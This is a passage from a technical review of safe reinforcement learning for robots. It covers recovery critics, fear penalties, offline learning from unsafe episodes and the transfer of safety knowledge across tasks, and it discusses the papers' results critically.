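Later systems by Shithil and Liu and by Li, Lei and colleagues (*Failure-Aware RL*, 2026) instead store the action that the robot actually carried out. Both papers report good results. Their learners start from successful demonstrations of the task, which may be why they depend less on learning what is wrong with the actions they propose.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) argues that relabelling distorts learning with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy using only runs it has just produced. Its method leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update. In simulation, a four-legged robot trained with the full method fell 866 times, compared with about 52,000 for the paper's adaptation of Recovery RL and 37,600 for plain PPO with no recovery.

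This is weak evidence against the original Recovery RL, however. In the adaptation, the recovery policy takes over in certain states whatever action the learner proposes, so relabelling can't teach the learner which proposals are bad. In the original, the critic checks the proposed action, so the learner can avoid a takeover by proposing a safer one.

### What later systems changed

Li and colleagues replaced the critic with a world model that predicts a few steps ahead and estimates the chance of failure at each. When they put a Recovery RL critic back into their system, failures rose in all four simulated tasks, with the largest increase, 92%, in kicking a rolling ball. On a real robot arm, the full system had 73.1% fewer failures than the same kind of learner without protection. The team produced the arm's failure records by steering it into failures by remote control, which took 10 to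 20 minutes per task. In simulation, they added noise to the learner's own starting policy and recorded what went wrong. These records cover the mistakes this learner is likely to make, which is harder to do with another robot's history.

Shithil and Liu made the recovery policy take over when the critic had too little evidence for its estimate, as well as when the estimated risk was high. The robot then had 15 unsafe events on the USB task, compared with 32 when only high estimated risk triggered a takeover, and its final success rate rose from 66% to 83%. Extra interventions can therefore help a learner make progress, at least when failures were interrupting its practice.

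Daneshmand and colleagues studied the effects of a poor recovery policy. For their simulated four-legged robot, the policy completed only 70% to 91% of rescues, so they trained the learner to imitate its actions from successful rescues only. All 10 training runs reached the performance target with this selective imitation, compared with at most 2 of 10 without it. In another simulated body, a bad recovery policy caused about three times as many falls as having none. The team recommends measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

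In three simulated bodies, their learner fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often than plain PPO. When they also counted the falls from training the recovery policy, it fell about 21, 2 and 3 times less often. Reusing the recovery policy spreads those earlier falls over more learners, which is a strong reason to share one among robots that are similar enough.

### Fear as a penalty

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) put the knowledge of danger into the reward and described the result as fear. Their paper, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, aims to stop agents from forgetting dangers. A neural network that has learned to avoid a disaster sees fewer and fewer examples of it, and its policy can eventually drift back to the behaviour that caused it. A self-driving car with this fault would need to hit pedestrians periodically to retain what it had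 learned about avoiding them.

The remedy is a second network, $F$, that estimates the probability of disaster within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that preceded past disasters, which are stored permanently. The learner subtracts $\lambda F$ from the value of moving into a state. If the number of steps is too small, the penalty appears only once the disaster is inevitable, which is too late to help.

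Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward a learner can lose by using a fear model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger zones, and the fear model is accurate, the learner loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is only 0.005 when $\epsilon = 0.01$, but it rises to 0.25, a quarter of the maximum reward, for a robot that has to hand over parcels at the top of the stairs and spends half its time there.

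These agents had to experience disasters themselves, whereas Sanchez and colleagues gave their learner recordings of another agent's disasters. In their simulation, an agent must walk along a pavement to a goal, and stepping into the street ends the episode with no reward and no penalty. They recorded 38 sequences in which an agent died within three moves and 38 in which it made three harmless moves. A network with a memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. The learner then received a penalty whenever its last few images resembled the deadly sequences by more than a set threshold. In a simpler version, the network learned from only the last image of each sequence.

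| Condition | Mean steps survived, out of 150 | Mean fear penalty per episode | Mean task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

None of these agents learned the task, whereas a method that started from a known optimal policy earned about 0.77. We therefore can't tell from this study whether a learner restrained by the safety critic can still do its task, because an agent that stood still for 150 steps would get the best possible survival score.

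### Why fear of single images led to early death

The agent that feared single images died about twice as fast as the one with no fear. Sanchez and colleagues explain that it received some penalty at every step, even in safe places, so it was in the same position as the stairwell robot that is charged for every move. Suppose the goal is 40 steps away and worth 0.73, the street is 5 steps away, and each step costs $c$. Walking to the goal is better than walking into the street only if

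$$0.73 - 40c > -5c,$$

which requires $c$ to be below about 0.02. The agent actually paid 29.6 over 60.8 steps, or 0.49 per step on average. And an agent that has never found the goal has nothing to set against the cost, so any constant penalty makes an early death the better choice.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a more general version of this result for idealised agents. In that paper, death is equivalent to a state with zero reward, so agents avoid it when their rewards are positive and seek it when their rewards are negative. Adding the same amount to every reward can therefore change whether an agent avoids or seeks death.

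A threshold avoids this by setting the penalty to exactly zero in safe places. The single-image agent seems to have had no threshold, so it differed from the others in two ways, which makes it hard to credit the longer survival to the use of sequences.

### Do the thresholds behave as the researchers say?

Sanchez and colleagues interpret their results as a steady trade-off between avoiding death and reaching the goal. A low threshold penalises even a loose resemblance to the deadly sequences and should produce the most cautious agent. As the threshold rises, the agent should become bolder, finding the goal more often but also dying more often.

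The table doesn't show this pattern. The agent with the middle threshold lived longest, and the one with the high threshold died sooner than the agent with no fear. The gap between the low and middle thresholds, 6.7 steps, is smaller than the reported spread of either result, so their order may be due to chance. The high threshold had the best peak reward for finding the goal, but the middle one had the worst, and the average rewards are all practically zero.

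The researchers suggest that episodes were shorter with the low threshold because that agent found the goal more often, which also ends an episode. This can't be the main reason. The reward for reaching the goal falls in proportion to the steps taken, so an episode that earns a reward of $r$ ends about $150r$ steps early. With an average reward of 0.001, reaching the goal shortened the average episode by only about 0.15 steps.

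Hardly any episodes ended at the goal, so nearly all those that ended early did so because the agent died. Even the longest-lived agent averaged 135.4 steps out of 150, which is possible only if about a tenth or more of its episodes ended early. It therefore died roughly 100 times or more in 1,000 episodes, while the agent without fear died at least 230 times.

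## Learning a whole policy from data that include unsafe episodes

A learner with a safety critic still has to practise, and it sometimes fails while practising. In *offline safe reinforcement learning*, the learner instead gets its complete policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes, good and bad, and the robot moves only after training ends. Training then can't hurt anyone, but the learner also can't try out its policy and discover where it is wrong.

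### Why imitation copies the failures

Each recorded step carries a reward and also a *cost*, a number above zero if the step broke a safety rule. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(\tau)\right] \le \kappa,$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the total reward and total cost of an episode $\tau$, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The limit applies to the average. If a fall down the stairs costs 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.05, a robot that falls in five runs out of 100 is within the limit.

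*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) adds a second condition, that the policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour, because there is no data on the results of other behaviour.

But some of the behaviour in the records is what the learner should avoid. The simplest way to stay close to the data is *behaviour cloning*, or plain imitation, which picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose source agents reached the top of the stairs 100 times and drove over the edge 20 times. If $p$ is the probability that the imitator drives over the edge, training maximises

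$$20 \log p + 80 \log (1-p),$$

and the maximum is at $p = 0.2$. The imitator falls exactly as often as its teachers did, because the costs appear nowhere in the formula.

Gong and colleagues note that training becomes unstable when the log-likelihood of unsafe episodes is given a minus sign to make them less probable. Because $\log p$ has no lower bound, making a bad action rarer always improves the objective, even when the action is already very rare.

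### Where the benchmark's unsafe episodes come from

Researchers usually compare methods on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It contains more than 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks, in which simple robots steer around hazards, walking robots keep to a speed limit, or cars drive through traffic. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used all 38 tasks.

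Liu and colleagues produced the episodes by training many policies on each task with different cost limits. A policy with a loose limit breaks more rules and often earns more reward. They then removed some of the episodes with nearly the same total reward and cost, so that the rest would be more varied. The unsafe episodes therefore mostly show competent agents breaking rules to earn more reward, unlike the accident videos from which some driving models learn. The source agents also had the same bodies and tasks as the learner, which makes the transfer about as easy as it can be.

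The cost limits are also generous. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 for the driving tasks and one set of robot tasks, and 20, 40 and 80 for the other set. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, a policy can commit 80 violations in an episode and still count as safe under the highest limit. That may be acceptable when a violation means briefly entering a marked zone, but not when it means falling down the stairs.

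### Sorting whole episodes

A strong baseline is to discard every episode above the cost limit and imitate the rest, so the policy learns nothing from the failures. In tests by Liu and colleagues, policies trained this way stayed within the limit on most tasks but earned low rewards.

More elaborate methods that estimate future cost, much as a safety critic does, gave erratic results. One of them, CPQ, used only about 5% of the allowed cost in the driving tasks but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode. In one of the robot tasks, it exceeded the limit nearly tenfold. Liu and colleagues attribute these erratic results to the hard limit. If the method slightly underestimates the cost of a policy near the limit, the penalty disappears and the policy becomes unsafe, while an overestimate produces a policy that does almost nothing.

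Gong and colleagues avoid estimating costs step by step and instead sort whole episodes into desirable and undesirable. Every episode above the cost limit is undesirable. Of the safe ones, those with the highest rewards are desirable and those with the lowest can join the undesirable group. The researchers first train an imitator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on all the data, and then train the final policy $\pi$ as a classifier. Each episode gets the score

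$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and the probability that the episode is desirable is $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$.

With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the probability that an episode is desirable is $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is how many times as likely the recorded actions are under the new policy as under the imitator. This probability starts at 0.5 for every episode. To classify the episodes correctly, the policy has to make good ones more likely and bad ones less likely. The pressure on a bad episode is proportional to its current probability of being desirable, so it drops from 0.5 to about 0.01 by the time the policy has made the episode a hundred times less likely. This solves the problem with the minus sign, because training nearly stops pushing a bad episode's likelihood down once the episode is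 rare enough.

| Benchmark suite | Imitating everything | Imitating safe episodes | Classifying episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | reward 0.46, cost 3.03 | reward 0.34, cost 0.75 | reward 0.40, cost 0.92 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | reward 0.64, cost 3.36 | reward 0.52, cost 0.82 | reward 0.61, cost 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | reward 0.42, cost 2.06 | reward 0.18, cost 0.58 | reward 0.53, cost 0.55 |

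In these averages from Gong and colleagues, a cost of 1 equals the limit. In driving, classification nearly triples the reward compared with imitating safe episodes, at about the same cost. In Safety Gymnasium, it increases the reward only slightly and has a higher cost.

Part of the gain may come from favouring high rewards and not from the failures. In three tasks, the researchers trained on each group of episodes alone. The desirable episodes gave high rewards and fairly low costs, and adding the undesirable ones improved the results further. The undesirable episodes alone gave very low rewards and, in one task, very high costs. A policy trained only on what to avoid can still choose many other actions that are just as bad.

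Sorting whole episodes also penalizes harmless moves. If a robot leaves its dock, drives ten tiles and falls, training makes all of those moves less likely. With a discount below 1, the last move, which caused the fall, counts for less than the first. The method relies on the harmless moves also appearing in good episodes, which make them more likely again.

### Failures to judge by, successes to copy

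A more precise way to use the failures is to let them affect only the estimate of how good a situation is. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, did this for a wheeled robot that crosses cluttered rooms without a map. An earlier policy had produced the records, and nine out of ten recorded steps came from successful runs and the rest from collisions. Both kinds train the value functions $Q$ and $V$, but the policy maximises

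$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\text{successes}}\left[\, e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))} \log \pi(a \mid s) \,\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly values influence the policy. This is imitation of the successful runs, with more weight on actions that turned out better than usual for their state.

Suppose a robot squeezes past a cabinet in one successful run and goes around it in another. Plain imitation copies both routes equally. If other robots hit the cabinet, their records lower the value of squeezing past. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference in value of 1, the policy gives the wide route $e$ (about 2.7) times as much weight as the narrow one.

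The same formula explains why adding the collisions to the imitation data is harmful. An exponential is never zero, so even an action with a value 3 below average gets a weight of 0.05, and the policy learns to copy it a little. In simulation, the robot collided in 14.8% of runs when trained on the mixed data, 13.1% when trained to imitate only successes, and 10.9% when trained with the split method. Real robots using the split policy completed the test routes without a collision.

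The fairest comparison is with the same algorithm trained on successes alone, which collided in 12.3% of runs. With collision records added, it collided only 1.4 fewer times per 100 runs, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either result. The small gain isn't surprising, since this policy can only choose among actions from successful runs. If no successful run contains an emergency stop, the policy can't learn one from collision records. Collisions also made up only 1.5% of each batch used to train the value functions, a limit the researchers set to keep the robot from becoming too cautious.

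*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division of labour to planning. Its system, VINE, builds on a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Before the robot moves, a planner lists possible sequences of subgoals, such as "push the can aside" and then "put the fish in the drawer". It predicts how the objects would be arranged after each subgoal and estimates the probability of reaching the goal before an irrecoverable failure. The robot then carries out the most promising sequence, using movements learned from successes only.

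The source agents were people who operated the robot arm by remote control in a simulator. In one task they had to insert several plugs into a power strip, and 218 of their 450 attempts failed. Success rates depended on the order in which they inserted the plugs, so a planner can use these data to choose a different order.

With the failure data, VINE succeeded in 61% of plug insertions, compared with 50% for a version that planned with successes only. With unfamiliar plugs, strips or placements, the success rates were 42% and 29%. A standard vision-language-action model's success rate fell from 48% to 30% when it learned from the failures directly, with the outcome of each attempt as an extra input.

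VINE plans only once, at the start, so it can't respond if a plug slips halfway through. Its probabilities also depend on how well the human operators did, and an order that people found awkward may be easy for the robot.

### Steering away from a model of failure

In *Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning*, or AFIL, the failures influence the robot's movements while it acts. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, start from a vision-language-action model that produces a movement by starting from random numbers and correcting them in several small steps. They add a second, smaller generator and train it on failed attempts, so that it becomes good at producing movements that fail. At each step both generators propose a correction, and the software combines them:

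$$c = c_{\text{success}} - \lambda\, c_{\text{failure}}, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two proposals and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. If the proposals point the same way, $\lambda$ is zero and the failure generator has no effect. If they are at right angles, $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, and if they point in opposite directions, it is $2\alpha$.

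The adjustment is needed because most failed attempts begin well. A robot that drops a cube has usually reached for it correctly, so avoiding everything it did would also mean avoiding the cube. On a long task with a can and a banana, the success rate was 59% with a fixed $\lambda$ and 71% with the adaptive one.

On a real robot arm that had to pick up a yellow cube, steering raised the success rate from 50% to 92%, with 50 trials per setting. Both settings used the same trained model and differed only in whether steering was on, so the comparison isolates the effect of steering. From one starting position, the arm succeeded in none of ten trials without steering and in eight of ten with it.

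Besides using failures for steering, the team repaired failed attempts in simulation with a motion planner and added the repaired versions to the successes. When the robot had to lift an unfamiliar cylinder, this raised the success rate from 15% to 53%, and steering added another 9 points. In unfamiliar conditions, examples of how to recover from a failure may be more useful to a robot than examples of the failure itself.

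Too much steering lowers the success rate. In a cube-stacking task, the rate was 85% with $\alpha = 1$ but 76% with $\alpha = 5$, about the same as for a model trained on repaired failures without steering. The failures also came from the model's own earlier attempts, and failures from another robot might point the second generator in less useful directions. Finally, a failure here was an unfinished task, which is much easier to collect than a crash.

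### When the records contain almost no failures

Operators of expensive machines try to avoid crashes, so a person supervising a robot will usually stop it just before it hits something. The record then ends in a state that looks safe, although the robot was moving too fast to avoid the obstacle. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* that ordinary methods treat such states as safe because they aren't labeled unsafe.

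The PROCO method replaces the missing failures with a written description of the danger. A large language model reads what the state variables mean and which states are forbidden, then writes a short program that marks states as safe or unsafe. The model is told to make the program stricter than the description. The researchers then check that the program flags every one of up to 100 real unsafe examples and no more than a set share of the safe records. If the program fails either check, the language model gets the results and tries again.

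PROCO then trains several models on the records to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, it uses them to simulate a few steps of the current policy with random noise, and keeps only the simulated runs that end in an unsafe state. A reachability critic learns from these runs whether any action can still avoid a violation, using the worst case among the models' predictions. The policy learns only from the real records, with the critic's estimates as a guide.

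The strict program makes up for errors in the prediction models. Suppose that a prediction drifts by 5 centimetres per step and the robot can no longer stop when it is ten steps from a wall. Predicting the impact requires looking ten steps ahead, when the error will be 50 centimetres. If the program marks the last stretch before the wall as unsafe, the simulation may need only three steps, and the error is 15 centimetres. In navigation tasks, where the models were less accurate, longer simulations made the final policy less safe.

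Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks after removing all the unsafe data from the training set. They added PROCO to three existing methods and counted a task as safe if the policy averaged at most ten violating steps per episode.

| Base method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Mean reward, alone | Mean reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
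| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

FISOR reduced violations from an average of 107 steps per episode to 6. It also reduced the reward by 72%, although some of the original reward came from breaking the rules. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 1 the best. In five of the 15 tasks that became safe, the reward was 0.03 or less, so the robots were safe mainly because they accomplished almost nothing. In two tasks with walking robots, however, PROCO kept a reward of about 0.5 with no violations.

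The test data were also more favorable than a cautious operator's log would be. The researchers deleted the violations, but the source agents had still driven right up to the hazards, so the records contained many of the states that lead to a violation. A log from a robot that always kept well away from hazards would give the simulations fewer useful starting points. Someone also has to know the danger well enough to describe it, whereas a failure record can reveal a hazard nobody had thought of.

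### When episodes end at the failure

Offline learners can also become cautious without a description of danger or cost labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on recordings of a simulated one-legged hopping robot from *D4RL* (Fu, 2020), a general collection of offline learning datasets. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. The resulting policies often hopped better and stayed upright longer than the recorded agents, and some beat policies trained on the correct rewards.

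The explanation is that offline algorithms are usually pessimistic about anything outside the data, and the data contain nothing after a fall because recording stops when the hopping robot falls.

For the robot near the stairwell, let every reward be 0, let the value of any unrecorded state be −10, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The records stop after the robot drives over the edge, so that move is worth $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$. The detour stays within the records all the way to the dock and is worth 0, so the robot takes it, even though the data contain no penalty for falling. Even if someone labels the dock −1 by mistake, the seven-move detour is worth about −0.53, which is still much better than −9. A pessimistic offline learner treats the missing future after a fall as the worst possible outcome, whereas a robot that learns by trial and error loses only its future reward when it falls.

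This works only if the software treats the end of a record as missing data. If it marks the fall as a proper ending with a value of 0, falling is as good as any other outcome when all rewards are zero. Li, Misra and colleagues therefore removed the final transitions from the hopping robot's data when they trained with wrong rewards. The algorithm also has to look far enough ahead. An agent that only imitates the data still drives over the edge, because it copies the last move before the fall like any other move.

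The effect disappears when all episodes have the same length. In the D4RL recordings of a running robot, every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Varied data also weaken the effect, because they contain many ways to survive and the learner needs a correct reward to identify the useful ones. This complicates the case for pooling records from many agents. If some records continue after a crash, the data cover the crash and its aftermath, and the learner avoids them only if someone has labelled them as bad.

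Li, Misra and colleagues also removed every step with a safety cost from a set of benchmark data and trained two strongly pessimistic algorithms on the rest. In most tasks these matched the best specialised safety methods while keeping safety costs low, although the researchers call the results preliminary. This seems to conflict with the results of Xue and colleagues, whose base methods broke the rules in nearly every task after similar filtering. The difference may come from the algorithms, since Xue and colleagues tested neither of the pessimistic ones, and several of their base methods rely on weighted imitation, which can follow a recorded path to the point where the path ends.

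The same mechanism can also produce the wrong behaviour. If technicians stop recording whenever a delivery robot reaches a customer, the successful runs are the short ones, and a pessimistic learner may learn to avoid customers. Software can prevent this by treating a success as a state the robot can stay in forever. But Li, Misra and colleagues warn that if the data favour the wrong behaviour in some less obvious way, even a correct reward won't produce the right policy.

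## Does knowledge of danger carry over to new tasks?

In most of the experiments so far, the learner had the same task as the source agents. Someone who buys a robot for several jobs would want to reuse what it learned from its failures whenever the goal changes, rather than have it fail again. This could work because the equation that defines a safety critic contains the failure mark, the next state and the next action, but no reward. Changing the goal from reaching the dock to delivering a parcel therefore doesn't directly alter the equation.

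### What has to stay the same

The old risk estimates remain right only if the same states still count as failures, the same actions still have the same effects, and the new goal doesn't lead the learner into states that the records don't cover. Risk also depends on what the agent does next, so a new policy can make the estimates wrong even in familiar states, unless the critic estimates risk under the best possible response or a filter removes risky follow-up actions.

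Researchers usually assume that the first of these conditions holds. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) explicitly assume that the set of unsafe states stays the same across tasks and only the reward changes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) similarly separates safety from the task. A filter that ignores the task keeps the agent inside a safe set, and the learner looks for the best behaviour within that set.

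This suits falls and collisions with walls, but not objects that a robot has to handle. In *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022), a robot arm lifts objects out of containers, and touching the container is a violation. If the arm's next job were to put the container on a shelf, it would have to touch the container. The old critic would still rate contact as a failure, so a filter would block the grasp, and the false alarm would persist however long the robot practised.

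The opposite error, rating a harmful action as safe, is more dangerous. Slack and colleagues point out that a household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot. A critic trained only on sponges would rate letting go as harmless, and the mistake would become apparent when the robot dropped the pot.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user redefine failure for each task. A robot sweeping clutter from a table may have to keep objects out of a certain region in one job and collect them there in another. The user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the filter measures how closely the current scene resembles it. This similarity replaces the distance to an obstacle in the reachability equation. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure, so the recordings don't need failure labels. For a given image, the filter worked about as well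 as one trained only for that failure.

With this method, the agent carries over its knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and each new task comes with its own definition of failure. But the user has to know the danger in advance and have a picture of it.

### From an easy task to a harder one

Srinivasan and colleagues kept the failure set fixed and tested whether a critic could protect an agent while it learned a harder task. The agent first practises an easy task where failures are tolerable, and learns a policy and a critic together. During this practice, the agent prefers actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe. It then starts the harder task with this policy, while the critic masks risky actions. A penalty also pushes the policy towards actions the critic would allow.

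The researchers tested this in three simulated domains. In the first, an agent whose movements are partly random must reach a goal beyond two lava pits. The shortest route is a narrow bridge between the pits, while a detour around them is slower but safe. With the critic, the agent's fall rate during learning was only 1%.

In the second domain, a four-legged robot called Minitaur practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. While learning to walk faster, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it, although it had practised the same easy task in both cases.

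In the third domain, a five-fingered hand practised turning a cube by 90 degrees and then had to turn it by 135 degrees without dropping it. Srinivasan and colleagues compared their method with four earlier safety methods and with an ordinary learner that had no safety method, and all of them went through the same two phases. Their learner dropped the cube least often, but the ordinary learner became better at turning it, so the critic was too cautious for the new task.

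Part of this caution may come from how the researchers trained the critic. In their theory, the critic's estimates are based on the filter also checking all later actions. In practice, they calculated its training targets from the unfiltered policy's next actions, because early in training the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. The estimates therefore include risks that the filter would have prevented.

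For Minitaur, the critic made learning faster as well as safer. Without it, performance repeatedly collapsed when the robot tried unsafe movements that ended the episode early, and the robot could learn little about walking from episodes that ended in a fall after a few steps.

The risk threshold and the critic's discount also carry over to the new task. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both during practice, since testing values on the harder task would be unsafe. With their default threshold of 0.1 and discount of 0.7, the filter can block an action at most six steps before a certain fall. A robot that walks a third faster covers a third more ground in those six steps, so a warning that came early enough during practice may come too late.

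In the lava domain, the agent took the detour when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

These experiments support reusing a critic, but the new tasks were close to the old ones. Minitaur had to walk somewhat faster, and the hand had to turn the same cube 50% farther.

### When the same action has a different effect

Srinivasan and colleagues also raised the friction under Minitaur's feet by 25% after practice, and report that their method still worked. Real robots change more drastically, for instance when a motor fails. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) assume that such changes alter which actions lead to failure states, but not which states count as failures. They propose training a critic on accident logs from earlier robots, then adapting it with a small sample of data from the changed robot.

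A critic trained on all the logs together would have to compromise between robots that behave differently. Luo and colleagues instead use *meta-learning*, which here means looking for starting weights that a short correction can make accurate. Let $\psi$ be the critic's weights and $L_j(\psi)$ its error on the records of robot $j$. Training calculates what one correction of size $\alpha$ would do for each robot,

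$$\psi'_j = \psi - \alpha \nabla L_j(\psi),$$

and then adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the sum of the errors $L_j(\psi'_j)$ that would remain. The starting critic may be mediocre for every robot, provided that a little data from any one of them makes it good.

In five simulated tasks, this cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods while keeping task performance similar. The advantage over pooling the logs was largest for two running robots that each had a joint without power. It was small in two navigation tasks, and Luo and colleagues suspect this is because similar behaviour was safe whatever the dynamics. For one of the running robots, they also trained on logs with unpowered joints and tested with joints at 50% to 95% of full power. The adapted critic again led to fewer violations than one trained on pooled logs.

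The "small sample" still contains many failures. For the same robot, it had 40,000 steps, and the robot's head was touching the ground in about 2,400 of them. Results were nearly as good with a quarter of the sample, which would contain about 600 such steps, but got worse with an eighth. An owner can't collect this sample if one fall breaks the robot. The logs came from simulated runs, not real accidents, so the experiments don't test the proposal to use accident logs.

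A robot may not need new failures to learn from if someone can define failure in advance. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. The policies did well with the patients they had trained on but often broke the safety limits with new patients, whose bodies respond differently to insulin.

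The researchers then added a separate filter that predicts a patient's blood sugar after each candidate action. Its prediction model mixes several learned response patterns, and the patient's readings determine the proportions. With the filter, patients' time in the target range rose by 13% to 14% for the stronger policies. Doctors already know which blood sugar levels are dangerous, so the filter only has to learn how the new patient responds, which it can do from ordinary readings.

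But the filter's predictions were least reliable close to danger. Blood sugar counts as too low below 70 milligrams per decilitre, and noise made the predictive check overreact between 60 and 80, so Kwon and colleagues switched it off in that range.

### Transferable instincts and skills

Grbic and Risi changed the task itself. In their simulation, a policy first learns to reach a target in a world without hazards. The researchers then freeze it, add hazard zones, and train a second network, the "instinct", to keep the policy out of them. The agent's final action is a blend,

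$$a = m\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{instinct}},$$

where the instinct network chooses $m$ between 0 and 1. At $m = 1$ the policy is in full control, and at $m = 0$ the instinct is.

Next, a new policy with random weights learned to press buttons or push a box while the already trained instinct network protected it. In the button task, the median number of collisions over all of training was 608, about one per hundred episodes. A policy that had trained with hazards but had no instinct network also carried some caution over to the new tasks, but it collided considerably more often. The protected agent moved more carefully and received slightly less reward in the button task. Grbic and Risi add that it may sometimes have been unable to move when hazards blocked its way.

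Hazards looked the same to the agent's sensors in every task, which made the transfer easier. In the box task, all the hazards were also on one side of the map and the box and its goal were on the other, so the agent could deal with the hazards first and the box afterwards. A robot that has to pick up a parcel at the edge of a stairwell must do both at once.

The instinct also wasn't entirely independent of its first task. Its reward at each step was

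$$15\,(1 - 100h)\,m\,r,$$

where $h$ is 1 in a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, and $r$ is the progress towards the old target. Taken literally, this rewards the instinct if the agent enters a hazard while moving *away* from the target, because the bracket and $r$ are then both negative. The flaw evidently didn't prevent useful transfer, but it shows how the old goal can get into a supposedly general sense of danger.

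Slack and colleagues address the sponge and the pot more directly with SAFER, which learns *skills*, meaning reusable movements, from recorded steps labeled for safety and success. A new policy then chooses among these skills instead of issuing raw motor commands. The system infers a safety context from the last few camera images, so the same movement can be likely in one situation and unlikely in another. Training makes safe actions more probable and unsafe ones less probable. Lowering the probability of unsafe actions can cause the minus-sign problem that Gong and colleagues describe, so the researchers freeze that part of training if it starts to diverge.

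SAFER was evaluated on six of the harder tasks from a purpose-built set of 40 simulated grasping tasks, with 50,000 steps of practice on each. It succeeded in 61% of attempts on average, compared with 16% for PARROT, a method that learns its skills from good examples only. SAFER had about 2,800 safety violations over the six tasks, and PARROT had about 10,500. Without the safety context, success on two of the tasks never exceeded 10%, whereas the full system reached 87% and 54%.

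Labelled failures clearly helped, but the evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks. The six evaluation tasks seem to have been among the 40 that supplied the records, so they may not have been new. In all six, the violation was touching the container, so the experiments don't test whether the safety context can distinguish a pot from a sponge. The number of violations also varied widely, from 7 in one task to 1,707 in another.

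### Why safe behaviour may be harder to generalise

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* gives reasons to expect that knowledge of danger will carry over poorly to new tasks, even when the set of failures is fixed. Its learners received a description of the task and learned to copy a teacher from examples. On new tasks, their actions differed more from the teacher's when the teacher was the safe one.

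In one setting, a simulated quadcopter has to fly to a given target. Its airspace contains 25 forbidden boxes that stay in place while the targets change, with 30 targets for training and 10 for testing. One safe teacher flies around the boxes, and another has learned to withstand pushes of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight.

In a second setting, a small language model fills in customer records through a web browser, with 24 kinds of task for training and 6 for testing. The safe teacher warns the user before certain steps, such as saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The learner never sees the rules for when to warn and has to infer them from examples.

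The third setting is an abstract control problem. The task determines how much each deviation from the desired state matters, and safety means coping with the worst possible disturbance.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract control | Safe | 1.5% | 63% |
| Abstract control | Ignores safety | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids boxes | 0.8% | 12% |
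| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.8% | 14% |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

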